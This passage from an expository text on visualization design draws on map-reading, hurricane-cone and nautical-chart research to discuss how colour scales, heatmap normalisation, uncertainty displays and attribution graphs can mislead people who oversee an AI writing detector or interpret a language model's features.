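| Hue (red, green, blue) | Not as more or less | No | Separating evidence for "AI" from evidence for "human" |
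| Shape | No | No | Telling features from error nodes |
| Orientation | Not as more or less | No | The direction of an arrow |

A highlight's shade can show the magazine editor which word contributed more to the detector's label. If she needs to know how much more, the screen should also have a bar or a number. A heatmap that runs from blue through green to red is harder to read than one that darkens in a single colour, because the reader has to remember the order of the hues.

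Bertin mostly summarised what he saw working in practice and cited little research. Experiments have since supported parts of his scheme and complicated others, including his treatment of size.

### Circles that look too small

James Flannery, a student of Robinson's, asked people to compare circles for his 1956 doctoral thesis. They underestimated how much larger the big circles were, by a fairly consistent amount:

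apparent ratio = (true ratio of areas)^0.87

By this formula, a circle with ten times the area of another looks only about 7.4 times as large. Flannery compensated by exaggerating the difference. A circle's area is proportional to the value it represents when its radius scales with the value to the power of 0.5, and he raised that exponent to 0.57. A value ten times as large then gets a circle with about 14 times the area.

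Cartographers disagree about this correction. People vary widely in how they judge area, so an adjustment that suits the average reader misleads others. Later studies also found effects of different magnitudes. In 1976 Carleton Cox concluded that the correction was inadequate. In his tests, readers made the best estimates when the legend included a small, a medium and a large symbol.

In an attribution graph that sizes its nodes by influence, a feature with 40% of the influence would probably look less than ten times as important as one with 4%. Bars of equal width avoid this, because people judge lengths better than areas. Size can also suggest the wrong quantity, as when people mistake the widening cone on a hurricane forecast for a growing storm.

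### Why darker looks like more

*The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations* describes how people expect darker colours to mean larger quantities, and expect the same of more opaque colours. In early experiments, participants who saw coloured maps without legends reported that the darker regions had more of whatever the map showed.

Readers expect darker colours to mean larger numbers, even when a legend reverses the scale. Karen Schloss and colleagues showed participants invented data on sightings of alien animals. The legend gave darker colours to larger numbers on half the trials and to smaller numbers on the other half. Participants answered faster when darker meant more. *Decision making with visualizations* offers the general explanation that readers have to convert an unconventional display in their heads, which can add time and errors.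 Its example is a graph of an animal population with the vertical axis upside down, so that growth looks at first like decline.

Dashboards often have a dark mode, which can make the two expectations conflict. Suppose the detector's highlights are yellow and become more opaque as a word's contribution rises. On a white page, the strongest highlight is both the darkest and the most opaque. On a black page, it is still the most opaque but is now the lightest. Psychologists are still working out how such expectations combine. *Understanding the opaque-is-more bias and saturated-is-more bias* (Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss, 2026) examines opacity together with a similar expectation about vivid colours. Until this is clearer, a designer should test the highlights separately on each background.

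### Two maps from the same nine numbers

Many maps sort values into a few classes and give each class one shade. The mapmaker chooses where one class ends and the next begins. The table shows invented burglary rates for nine districts, with two common ways of dividing the rates into three classes. In the first, each class covers an equally wide range of values (2–8, 8–14 and 14–20). In the second, each class has the same number of districts.

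| District | Burglaries per 1,000 homes | Classes of equal width | Classes of equal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Pale | Pale |
| B | 3 | Pale | Pale |
| C | 4 | Pale | Pale |
| D | 5 | Pale | Medium |
| E | 6 | Pale | Medium |
| F | 7 | Pale | Medium |
| G | 9 | Medium | Dark |
| H | 12 | Medium | Dark |
| I | 20 | Dark | Dark |

The first map shows a mostly safe city with one bad district. On the second, a third of the city is dark. Districts A and F look the same on the first map, although F's rate is three and a half times as high. On the second, G looks as bad as I, which has more than twice as many burglaries, and C and D look different although their rates are almost equal.

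*Map Interpretation* (Prestby, 2025) reproduces two maps by the cartographer Daniel Huffman that show the same data on gun violence. One puts most places into classes shaded pale green, so the violence looks like a minor issue. The other uses many classes, all in dark, saturated reds, and adds a crosshair.

The detector's designer makes the same choice if she gives highlights three strengths. If each strength covers the same number of words, a third of the words get the strongest highlight in every submission, even one where no word contributed much. Fixed limits that mean the same thing in every submission avoid this. A continuous range of shades has no class breaks, but the designer still has to decide which value gets the darkest shade.

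### Heatmaps scaled to their own maximum

Software usually turns attribution scores into shades by dividing each score by a maximum:

shade = score ÷ maximum

The maximum can come from the one input on the screen or from a larger set. Suppose the detector labels two submissions "AI". The most influential word contributed 0.90 to the label in the first submission and 0.09 in the second. These scores are invented, and for simplicity the other words' scores fall off at the same rate in both submissions.

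| Word | Score in first submission | Score in second submission | Shade if each has its own maximum | Shade if both use 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.90 | 0.09 | 100% in both | 100% and 10% |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.045 | 50% in both | 50% and 5% |
| Third | 0.18 | 0.018 | 20% in both | 20% and 2% |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0% in both | 0% and 0% |

When each heatmap is scaled to its own maximum, the two are identical, and the editor cannot tell that the highlighted words in the second submission contributed only a tenth as much to the label. She may accept a weakly supported label because its heatmap looks as convincing as any other.

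In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) scale heatmaps for image classifiers that detect disease and damage in barley grains by dividing all the scores in a set by the same number. They prefer to divide by the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the scores do not exceed, because the maximum may be an outlier. If one score in a thousand is 9.0 and the next highest is 0.90, dividing by the maximum shades the 0.90 score at only 10% of full darkness. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, such outliers can make everything else on a heatmap look about equally important. Dividing by the 99th percentile gives the top 1% of scores the darkest shade and keeps the rest distinguishable.

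Scaling each image separately can also make something appear where it is absent. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which presents a method for showing where an image classifier detects a chosen concept, compared separate scaling with limits estimated from example images with and without the concept. Separate scaling could look competitive on images that contained the concept, but it substantially increased the apparent activation on images that did not. Separate scaling gives each image's highest score the darkest shade, even when that score is low.

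A third comparison is between relevant and irrelevant parts of an image. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) studies heatmaps made by hiding random cells of a picture and recording how the classifier responds. When most cells stay visible, an irrelevant cell gets credit for the relevant ones visible with it. The more often this happens, the smaller the difference between relevant and irrelevant cells becomes. Readers can see that change on a colour scale shared across maps, but a scale that runs from each map's minimum to its maximum hides it by stretching even a tiny difference across the full range of colours.

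Scaling each heatmap separately is legitimate when the goal is to compare where different methods place relevance. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, removes the minus signs from every heatmap and then rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so that it can make this comparison between methods whose numbers are on very different scales. An overseer who received such a heatmap couldn't tell how strong the evidence is or whether it counts for or against the output, and she needs to know both.

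A common scale has limits too. Tětková and colleagues expect scores to be comparable across images only within one attribution method, so a dashboard that offers several methods needs a separate scale for each. Weak patterns also nearly disappear on a common scale, which could matter to an auditor looking for a small but systematic fault. A button could let her strengthen the colours, as long as the screen then shows the factor, such as "colours strengthened 10 times".

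### A wedge chart that enlarges differences

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a display of model internals for people who design their own chatbots. The user writes instructions for the chatbot, and the system measures how far the model's activations point in directions associated with traits such as empathy or toxicity. A circular chart shows 16 traits as wedges around an inner ring. Each wedge extends outwards in proportion to its trait's score, from 0 to 1.

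The scale is a good example of a fixed one. The researchers asked another model for instructions that would elicit each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible, and used the most extreme results to set the limits. A chatbot whose scores are all low therefore gets short wedges. If the scale were set by the chatbot's own highest score, at least one wedge would always be long.

The wedges' shape causes a different problem, because a wedge gets wider as it gets longer. If the inner ring has radius r and the score is s, the wedge's area is proportional to

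(r + s)² − r² = s² + 2rs

Suppose r is 0.5. A score of 0.3 gives 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39, and a score of 0.6 gives 0.36 + 0.60 = 0.96, so doubling the score makes the area about 2.5 times as large. With no ring, doubling the score would quadruple the area, and with a very wide ring it would only slightly more than double it.

How much this misleads people depends on whether they judge the wedge by length or area. Those who judge length will see the correct ratio. Those who judge area will see a ratio of about 2.2 if Flannery's formula also holds for wedges, which nobody appears to have tested. The user study did not measure how accurately people read the wedges. Making the areas proportional to the scores would not solve the problem, because the lengths would then be wrong.

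Karny and colleagues considered bar charts and rejected them, partly because the trait at the top of a list attracts more attention. They also wanted users to recognise a personality from the chart's outline, in which a few strong traits appear as spikes. These are reasonable aims for a first impression. A pair of bars would be safer for someone comparing two scores, such as sycophancy before and after a change to the instructions. The existing pop-up with the exact percentage also helps.

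### Salience and knowledge on weather maps

Salience is how strongly a part of a display draws the eye, whatever its importance. It can affect a reader's answer even on a simple chart. *Decision making with visualizations* gives a hypothetical example in which a reader has to decide whether the average of two bars, 2.4 and 1.9, is closer to 2 or to 2.2. A quick reader chooses 2 because the axis has a prominent mark there, but the average is 2.15, which is closer to 2.2.

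Cartographers try to make the most relevant information the most salient. In 2010 Mary Hegarty, Matt Canham and Sara Fabrikant published three experiments on whether this helps. Participants inferred wind direction from weather maps that showed both air pressure and temperature. Wind direction depends on pressure, so the temperatures were irrelevant. Some maps made pressure more salient, and others temperature. The researchers recorded accuracy and eye movements before and after teaching participants the relevant meteorology.

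Before the lesson, salience made no difference to accuracy. Afterwards, participants were more accurate with the maps that emphasised pressure. Their eye movements depended mainly on the task and on what they had learned. The effect of design on where they looked did not fully match its effect on their accuracy. The researchers concluded that good design both directs the eye to the right place and makes the information there easier to process.

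Fabrikant, Rebich Hespanha and Hegarty report a less favourable result for design in a related study, *Cognitively Inspired and Perceptually Salient Graphic Displays for Efficient Spatial Inference Making*. They randomly assigned 30 geography students to one of two map styles that contained the same information. One imitated mass-media weather maps, with bright colours for temperature. The other muted the temperature colours and labelled the centres of high and low pressure in strong red and blue.

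The researchers first checked the maps with computer models of visual attention. One model predicted that people would look at the pressure centres on the redesigned map but not on the media map. Another rated the redesigned map as more cluttered, at 4.7 against 3.6, although its pressure labels still stood out. Clutter and emphasis are evidently separate properties, so reducing clutter does not automatically improve emphasis.

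Each student judged whether the arrow on each of 30 maps pointed in the true direction of the wind. They then had a 10 to 15 minute lesson on how pressure differences and the Earth's rotation steer the wind. Students had to explain their answers to practice problems aloud, and could continue only when the experimenter was satisfied. After the lesson, they judged 30 more maps.

| Measure | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
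|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, both map styles | 51% | 74% |
| Viewing time on the nearest pressure centre, both styles | 10.8% | 16.4% |
| Viewing time on the temperature legend, media map | 3% | 0.3% |
| Viewing time on the temperature legend, redesigned map | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The redesign kept untrained students from looking at the irrelevant legend, and the lesson had nearly the same effect on those using the media map. Students also answered faster with the redesigned map. But the map's style had no significant effect on accuracy before or after the lesson.

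The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 15 students per style and this much variation between them, a difference of less than about ten percentage points after the lesson would probably not have reached significance. Two-thirds of the arrows were wrong, so a student who rejected every one would have scored 67%, which makes the improvement to 74% less impressive. The study had no group without a lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

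The two sets of results differ on whether emphasis makes trained people more accurate, but in neither did it make untrained people more accurate. Students who did not know that pressure determines wind direction gained nothing from a map that drew their eyes to pressure. Similarly, an editor who does not know that detectors can penalise second-language writers may look at a bright card about second-language phrasing and not see why it matters.

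### Emotive colours and slanted titles

Colour also affects how people feel about a subject. Prestby describes a 2021 experiment by Cary Anderson and Anthony Robinson in which colours that suited a map's topic, such as dark ones for homicide, heightened participants' emotions. The effect was strongest for pleasant topics such as nature. Bright, playful colours on a map of homicides confused people, so a designer who uses cheerful colours to make a serious warning less emotional could confuse its readers.

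Titles can be just as influential. In a 2018 study by Ha-Kyung Kong and colleagues, people relied heavily on a chart's slanted title when they described its message. In a follow-up, people were more likely to dismiss the message if the title conflicted with their existing attitudes.

Readers rarely guard against such influences. Prestby reports experiments from 2024 in which only about a quarter of participants considered whether a map was trustworthy or deceptive without being asked. People do trust obvious propaganda less than maps that look scientific, so a sober-looking dashboard with a slightly loaded title could mislead more people than a garish one.

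None of these studies tested overseers, but if the detector's screen shows evidence for "AI" in red and evidence for "human" in green, the colours suggest guilt and innocence before the editor has read a word. Orange and blue would avoid that suggestion and be easier for people with red-green colour blindness to tell apart. A heading such as "Signs of AI writing" implies that the detector's label is correct, whereas "Features that raised the AI score" describes only what the system measured.

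### Setting up the detector's screen

To fix the colour scale, the designer could collect the word scores from 1,000 past submissions and use their 99th percentile as the value for the darkest shade. The scale should stay the same for every submission until the detector changes. If the software recalculated it from each day's submissions, the same score could get a dark shade on Monday and a lighter one on Tuesday. The legend should show the values of the darkest shade and a few lighter ones, as Cox's results for circles suggest.

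Emphasis is harder to set because influence and importance can differ. The compulsory card for second-language phrasing might have only 12% of the influence but matter more to the editor's decision than any other card. If brightness showed influence, this card would be among the faintest. The designer can instead show influence with a bar and mark compulsory cards with a heavy border that appears nowhere else on the screen. Running a computer model of visual attention on a screenshot would then be a quick way to check that the border stands out. It would not replace a test with people, because one of the two models Fabrikant and colleagues used predicted eye movements well on the redesigned map but badly on the media map.

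The weather experiments suggest spending at least as much effort on training as on colours. Editors could judge a set of past submissions whose authorship is certain, explain each decision aloud and get feedback before handling new ones. The set should include wrong labels with dark highlights and correct labels with faint ones, so that editors learn that a strong highlight shows a large influence on the detector, not that the detector is right. This training would teach less than the lesson on wind, which covered physical principles that hold on every weather map. Editors can learn what the colours mean and which errors the detector has made before, but nobody can yet teach them equally reliable rules for how its features work.

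## Showing uncertainty and missing information

A designer also has to show how uncertain a measurement is and where information is missing. Weather forecasters face the same problem when they map where a hurricane may go. Their best-known solution, the "cone of uncertainty", has appeared on American television since 2002, and researchers have studied in detail how people misread it.

### How forecasters build the cone

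The cone shows the probable path of a storm's centre over the next five days. According to the US National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters place circles along the predicted track at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of their forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years, and the cone is the area that the circles sweep out. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 25 nautical miles (46 kilometres) at 12 hours and 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) at 120 hours.

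About one storm centre in three should therefore lie outside its circle at any one of these times. If the errors at the eight times were unrelated, a storm would stay inside all eight circles only about 4% of the time (⅔ to the power of eight). Yet in 2024 the National Hurricane Center estimated a roughly 60–70% chance that the whole track stays inside the cone. The chance is higher because a storm that is on course after one day is more likely to be on course after two, and because a storm that follows the predicted path too slowly misses its circles but stays in the cone.

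The hurricane "cone of uncertainty" shows neither the storm's size nor the area it will damage. Its width doesn't show how confident forecasters are about a particular storm, because the cone is drawn from the same set of circles for every Atlantic storm in a season. *Building a better hurricane 'cone of uncertainty'* (Henson, 2022) describes how this became a problem with Hurricane Ian. Between about four and two days before landfall, the American and Canadian computer models forecast a path north towards the Florida Panhandle, while the European and British models forecast a curve towards the middle of Florida's Gulf coast. A single cone around one central path could not show that the forecasts had split into two groups.

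Forecasters have considered a cone that widens when the models disagree. In a 2018 study that Henson cites, such cones contained storms about as reliably as the official cone. But the forecaster James Franklin said the cones' size would vary wildly from one forecast to the next, and he recalled little enthusiasm for the idea.

The National Hurricane Center changed its cone in 2026. The Atlantic version is about 4–8% smaller than in 2025 because recent forecasts were more accurate. It shows inland as well as coastal warnings and uses one shade for all five days, where the old version marked the last two differently. Forecasters also issued an experimental cone and invited comments until 30 November. It uses ellipses with separate axes for errors in the storm's speed and direction, and is designed to contain 90% of storm centres. Henson (2026) reports in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone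 of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* that speed errors tend to be larger, so the experimental cone is mainly longer than the old one and only slightly wider.

The 90% figure may be too high. The National Hurricane Center bases each axis of the ellipse on the 90th percentile of one kind of error. If the two kinds were independent, a rectangle of that size would contain 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of storm centres. The ellipse cuts off the corners, which leaves about 74% if the errors also follow a normal distribution. The published description doesn't mention a correction for this.

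### What people read into the cone

In August 2004, the line down the middle of the forecast cone for Hurricane Charley pointed at Tampa Bay for more than a day. *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes how a new forecast moved the line about 100 miles south to Charlotte County at 2 p.m. on 13 August. Less than two hours later, Charley struck there with winds of 145 miles an hour. The county had been inside the cone for four days, but many residents had not left.

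A government survey later found that, in zones at risk even from a weak hurricane, about 53% of people had evacuated around Tampa Bay and 31% on the south-western coast, which includes Charlotte County. Roughly half of those who stayed in the south-west said they would have left if Charley had seemed to be heading straight for them. Evacuation also depends on official orders, transport and previous experience, so Broad and colleagues don't claim that the cone caused this. But the answers suggest that many people watched the forecast line and ignored the cone around it.

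Some television stations removed the centre line from the hurricane forecast cone. When the National Weather Service asked the public about removing it, 540 of 962 respondents preferred the original version with the line, 121 preferred dots without a line, and 201 preferred a row of coloured circles. One respondent had "mentally connected the dots", which defeated the purpose of removing the line. Others thought the alternatives showed a bigger cone, although all three were the same size. The respondents were volunteers with an interest in forecasts, and the survey measured only their preferences.

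In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021) showed a cone graphic to 2,847 Florida residents and tested their understanding with true-or-false questions.

| False statement | Respondents who thought it was true |
|---|---|
| The dotted part of the cone shows the storm at its largest | 58% |
| The cone shows all possible paths of the storm's centre | 48% |
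| Forecasters predict no damage outside the cone | 48% |
| The graphic shows the storm's forecast size | 44% |
| The graphic shows where damage will occur | 40% |

Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone itself correctly. Guessing on a true-or-false question produces a wrong answer half the time, so the error rates near 48% may reflect ignorance as much as a firm false belief. The 58% is harder to explain by guessing, and the single shade in the 2026 version should at least remove that misreading. The respondents were paid online workers, younger and better educated than Floridians overall. Better-educated respondents gave fewer correct answers about the dotted part and the graphic as a whole.

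People tend to treat a drawn boundary as the limit of the danger, which psychologists call the containment effect. Softening the boundary may not correct this. Henson reports an experiment in which two redesigned cones, with changes such as soft edges and repositioned text, did not improve understanding.

### Drawing possible paths instead

Forecasters can also run a model many times with slightly different starting data and draw each track as a line. The storm is more likely to pass where the lines are dense. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) reports three experiments comparing this kind of display with the cone. The participants were students in Utah, few of whom had experienced a hurricane.

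In the first experiment, 179 students saw either a cone or a set of tracks, with an oil rig somewhere on the map. They judged how large or how intense the storm would be if it reached the rig. Neither display showed whether size or intensity would change, so the right answer was always "the same as now". At the centre of the forecast, students with the cone raised their estimates of size by 0.69 of a step more than students with the tracks, on a nine-step scale, and their estimates of intensity by 0.85 of a step more. The cone widens because the forecast becomes less certain, but 70% of the students who saw it said afterwards that it showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks.

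The tracks reduced this mistake without removing it, and in the second experiment they caused another. Forty-three students saw two oil rigs about 100 kilometres apart and chose the one that would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the centre of the forecast was always the better choice, and one of the two rigs always lay on a drawn track. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated rate of correct choices was 99.7% when the nearer rig lay on a track and 64.2% when the farther one did. The difference was larger in the raw counts, where students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials in the first case and 304 of 688 in the second.

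A third experiment gave 35 other students the additional option of answering "equal damage". When students still picked a rig, they chose the farther one in 238 of 420 trials if it lay on a track and in 1 of 481 if it didn't. The tracks were only a sample of possible paths, so a rig between two tracks could be in as much danger as a rig on one. Students who read the overall pattern correctly could still give too much weight to a single track that touched the place they were asked about.

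Padilla and colleagues conclude that such displays are better for judging patterns or areas than for judging a single point. They also note that they gave the students little explanation of either display, so instructions might have prevented some of the mistakes.

### Moving dots

A moving marker leaves no line behind, so any one path might be less prominent. In *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues tested displays in which 18 small squares moved from the storm to the coast in about 0.15 seconds, each along a different possible path. Forty students decided whether to evacuate a town, knowing that an unnecessary evacuation would cost money but a hurricane striking an occupied town would cost more.

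With the cone, students were much less likely to evacuate towns just outside the boundary than towns just inside it, even though the instructions said that the cone contained only 67% of the predicted paths. This difference was about 18 percentage points smaller with the moving dots. But with the dots, students evacuated only 72% of towns near the centre of the forecast, compared with 94% with the cone, and the gap grew as the paths spread out. This is partly reasonable, because a wider spread lowers the risk to any one town. Still, a display that makes people at the edge more careful is a mixed success if it also makes people in the most danger less careful.

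People who know the cone well don't seem to read it better. In *The Impact of Familiarity on Visualizations of Spatial Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues compared 22 students in Colorado with 20 at a university in Pensacola, Florida. About six months earlier, Hurricane Sally had badly damaged the Pensacola area after successive forecasts had placed the city inside the cone, then just outside it, then inside again. The Florida students nevertheless chose to evacuate 78% of the towns inside the cone and not to evacuate 79% of those outside it. They used the cone's edge as the dividing line however wide the cone was. With the dots, both groups' decisions changed gradually with distance. The groups were small and may have differed in other ways, so the study can't show that experience made the containment effect stronger.

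The motion itself may not matter much. Witt and Clegg (2021), in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, found similar evacuation rates with moving dots and static lines, so the benefit probably comes from showing many paths at once. However, they tested towns at different distances from the centre of the forecast, whereas Padilla and colleagues compared a place on a drawn path with a place beside it, so it remains unclear whether motion prevents that error.

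Showing many possible paths can also reveal a split in the forecast, like the one before Hurricane Ian. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories* (Witt, Labe and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's judgements of risk depended on how dense the moving icons were and whether they formed one cluster or two.

### Grading the survey on a nautical chart

Unlike a storm forecast, which is uncertain because the storm hasn't arrived yet, a nautical chart can be uncertain because nobody has surveyed the sea floor properly. A printed depth looks the same whether a ship measured it with modern sonar or with a weighted rope in 1850. The International Hydrographic Organization, which sets standards for charts, therefore has a scheme for grading each area by the quality of its survey. The grades are called zones of confidence, and the table applies their error limits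 to a charted depth of 20 metres.

| Zone | Depth may be wrong by | Position may be wrong by | Has a survey covered the whole sea floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.7 m | 6 m | Yes |
| A2 | 1.4 m | 20 m | Yes |
| B | 1.4 m | 50 m | No; uncharted hazards are unlikely but possible |
| C | 3 m | 500 m | No; some depths probably differ from the chart |
| D | More than in C | More than in C | No; large differences are likely |
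| U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Zones A2 and B have the same limit for depth errors. The main difference is that surveyors searched the whole sea floor in A2, while in B they may have passed on either side of a rock without detecting it. The scheme thus separates errors in what the chart shows from the risk that it omits something. It also has a grade for areas nobody has assessed, so that mariners don't assume the data there is good.

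The symbols work less well than the categories. Electronic charts mark A1 with six stars, A2 with five, and so on down to two for D. The symbols therefore get lighter as the data gets less reliable, although navigators have more reason to notice unreliable data. The stars are also an optional layer on ships' screens, so a crew can sail through a D zone without seeing its grade. A dashboard designer could borrow the categories but put the strongest marks where the information is worst.

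### Gaps in an attribution graph

Attribution graphs already mark one kind of gap. An error node represents the part of a layer's output that the substitute model failed to reproduce:

error = original output − substitute's output

Adding the error back makes the graph's numbers match the original model exactly for that prompt. The error can be large. Without this correction, Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for a small, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a reader can't trace an influence back past one.

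Hiding these unreadable nodes would make a partial explanation look complete. Suppose that "Austin" gets 45% of its input from a "Texas" feature, 15% from a "capital" feature and 40% from error nodes (the numbers are invented). If the designer removes the error nodes and rescales the rest to 100%, "Texas" rises to 75% and "capital" to 25%. A hatched bar for the missing 40% would show the overseer how much of the input the method couldn't explain.

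The bar also needs a better label than "error", which an overseer could take to mean that the model made a mistake. "Not explained by this display" would be longer but clearer. The cone had a similar naming problem. Broad and colleagues found that 38% of the 101 newspaper articles they examined called it the "cone of probability", and they worried that readers would think the storm would probably follow the forecast.

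Unexplained input accumulates along a chain of steps. Suppose "Austin" gets 80% of its input from "Texas" and 20% from an error node, and "Texas" gets 80% from "Dallas" and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 0.80 because features supply 80% of the input at each step. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on "Austin" can be traced back to a word in the prompt, which is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. With five such steps, the traceable share falls to 33%. An overseer who wants to know whether an answer came from the prompt needs the replacement score.

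In the original method, neither score covers attention, and no error node marks the features that a graph misses because of this, such as the "correct answer" features in the question about the Second World War. A graph can therefore have a completeness score near 1 and still omit the reason for an answer. A chart would mark this gap as zone U, and a dashboard should label it separately, for example with "why the model attended to particular words: not examined". Researchers at Anthropic have since extended the method to attention, so the label should depend on which version the dashboard uses.

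Lindsey and colleagues' one-in-four success rate is also a measure of coverage, but it is based on very different evidence from the forecast cone's two-thirds. Forecasters can measure how far each storm ended up from its predicted position, and they update the cone's circles every year. The one-in-four rate depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what they found satisfying, so it might be much higher or lower for the prompts in an overseer's own work.

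An organization could build a record more like the forecasters' by testing the dashboard on 200 past outputs. For each output, the dashboard would predict how much suppressing the top group of features should lower its probability. The organization would then suppress those features and record how far off the prediction was. If the prediction was within 12 percentage points in 180 cases, the screen could show a predicted fall of 30 points as "18 to 42, right about 9 times in 10". Like the cone, this range would describe the average past case, so the error could be far larger on an unusual prompt, when the overseer most needs the range.

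### One graph or several

Researchers can produce very different graphs for the same output by changing the number of features, the pruning threshold or the random seed used in training. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of a Llama model, using the same data but different random seeds. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their features.

The designer can combine such results into one graph or show them separately. No experiment appears to have compared the two designs with overseers, but the hurricane studies suggest problems each might cause.

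| Display | What people did with hurricane maps | Likely mistake on a dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| One graph with a cut-off | Treated places outside the cone as safe | Treating features missing from the graph as irrelevant |
| One graph with wider outlines for less certain features | Took a widening cone for a growing storm | Taking a wide outline for a strong influence |
| Several graphs, each drawn in full | Overestimated the danger to a place on one drawn track | Giving too much weight to a feature found in only one graph |
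| Several graphs that vary widely | Evacuated fewer towns near the centre of the forecast | Hesitating to act on a reason that most of the graphs support |

Averaging training runs into a single graph can also hide disagreement between them. If five of ten runs attribute the detector's "AI" label mainly to formal connectives and the other five mainly to numbered headings, the averaged graph gives both features equal influence. The magazine editor would conclude that the detector relied on both, although no single run showed that. Separate graphs would show her that the method gives two incompatible explanations.

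Combining graphs is harder than combining storm tracks, which all use latitude and longitude. Features from different runs have no common coordinates, so someone has to decide which ones match before counting them. A mistake in matching could make one feature look like two rare ones, or merge two that do different things.

Even correct counts aren't probabilities. If second-language phrasing shows up in one run out of ten, this doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the detector relied on it, because the other nine runs may have split the pattern among several weak features. The count also depends on which runs the designer includes. Weather models have a similar problem. Henson notes that one European model produces 50 forecasts at a time and the main American one 30. Drawing them all would make the European model's forecasts look more likely because they have more lines. Seven nearly identical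 runs could similarly outweigh three different ones.

Padilla and colleagues' distinction between points and patterns suggests which display each user should get. The editor is judging one submission, which is like judging the risk to one oil rig. If she saw ten graphs, she might fix on whichever one contains a feature she was already worried about. She would probably do better with a single set of cards, each with a line such as "found in 9 of 10 runs", and a warning when the runs split into groups. A compulsory card should still appear if the hazard is found in only one run, with the count beside it, because leaving the card out would look like an all-clear.

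The separate graphs are more useful to an auditor who is looking for a pattern across hundreds of texts. She can check whether second-language phrasing becomes more common in every run when the writers are second-language speakers. If only one run shows the increase, she can suppress that feature and see whether the detector's labels change.

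## How heatmaps and other explanations change reliance on AI

Hurricane maps can only suggest how an overseer might misread a dashboard. Experiments on AI explanations are closer to the overseer's task. Participants see an AI's answer, with or without an explanation such as a heatmap, and decide whether to accept it.

In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often trusted interpretability tools too much, and that few could correctly describe what the tools' charts showed. Two years later Sunnie Kim and colleagues published HIVE, a method for testing visual explanations of image classifiers on people. The explanations they tested led participants to trust the classifier even when it was wrong, and did not help them enough to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

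Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accept correct AI advice and reject wrong advice. They classed the effect of the explanations and other aids as positive in seven experiments, negative in five and absent in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

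Many experiments present the AI's answer and its explanation together, so they can't show which one changed a person's mind. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students had to work out the grid's rule and pick the missing panel from eight options.

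Students first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was a heatmap in one half of the session and a few lines of text in the other. After each step, students rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Step | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
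| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When the AI's answer was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation.

With only 27 people, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and confidence rose by only a fifth of a point. Still, it rose without a detectable benefit, so editors' confidence, like their preferences, would be a poor test of new feature cards.

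### Heatmaps, text and probabilities compared

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard puzzles each. One group of 20 worked alone. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a text explanation, a heatmap, or the AI's probability for each of the eight options. The researchers picked the puzzles so that the AI was right on six of the ten.

Students working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. A student who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60%.

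Students gave heatmaps the lowest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, although only the differences in clarity were significant. But the researchers had scaled each heatmap separately and coloured it from blue through green to red, two choices that can mislead readers. The heatmaps also didn't show whether masking part of a panel raised or lowered the AI's score. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this design than against heatmaps in general.

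Students given text explanations accepted more of the AI's correct answers than students given probabilities (84.2% vs. 75.8%), but recovered from fewer of its wrong ones (16.2% vs. 37.5%). Neither difference was statistically significant, though recovery came close (p = 0.055 across the four groups). The groups also saw different puzzles and different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, wrote the text explanations, while a small network trained on this type of puzzle produced the probabilities. The small network's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

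### How the AI's error rate changes the ranking

Even if both differences were real, neither display would be better in every workplace. If q is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, people's accuracy is

with text = (1 − q) × 0.842 + q × 0.162

with probabilities = (1 − q) × 0.758 + q × 0.375

Text gains 8.4 percentage points on the AI's correct answers and loses 21.3 on its wrong ones. The two displays are equally good when

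q = agreement gained ÷ (agreement gained + recovery lost) = 8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 21.3) = 28%

Text does better while fewer than about 28% of the AI's answers are wrong, and probabilities do better above that.

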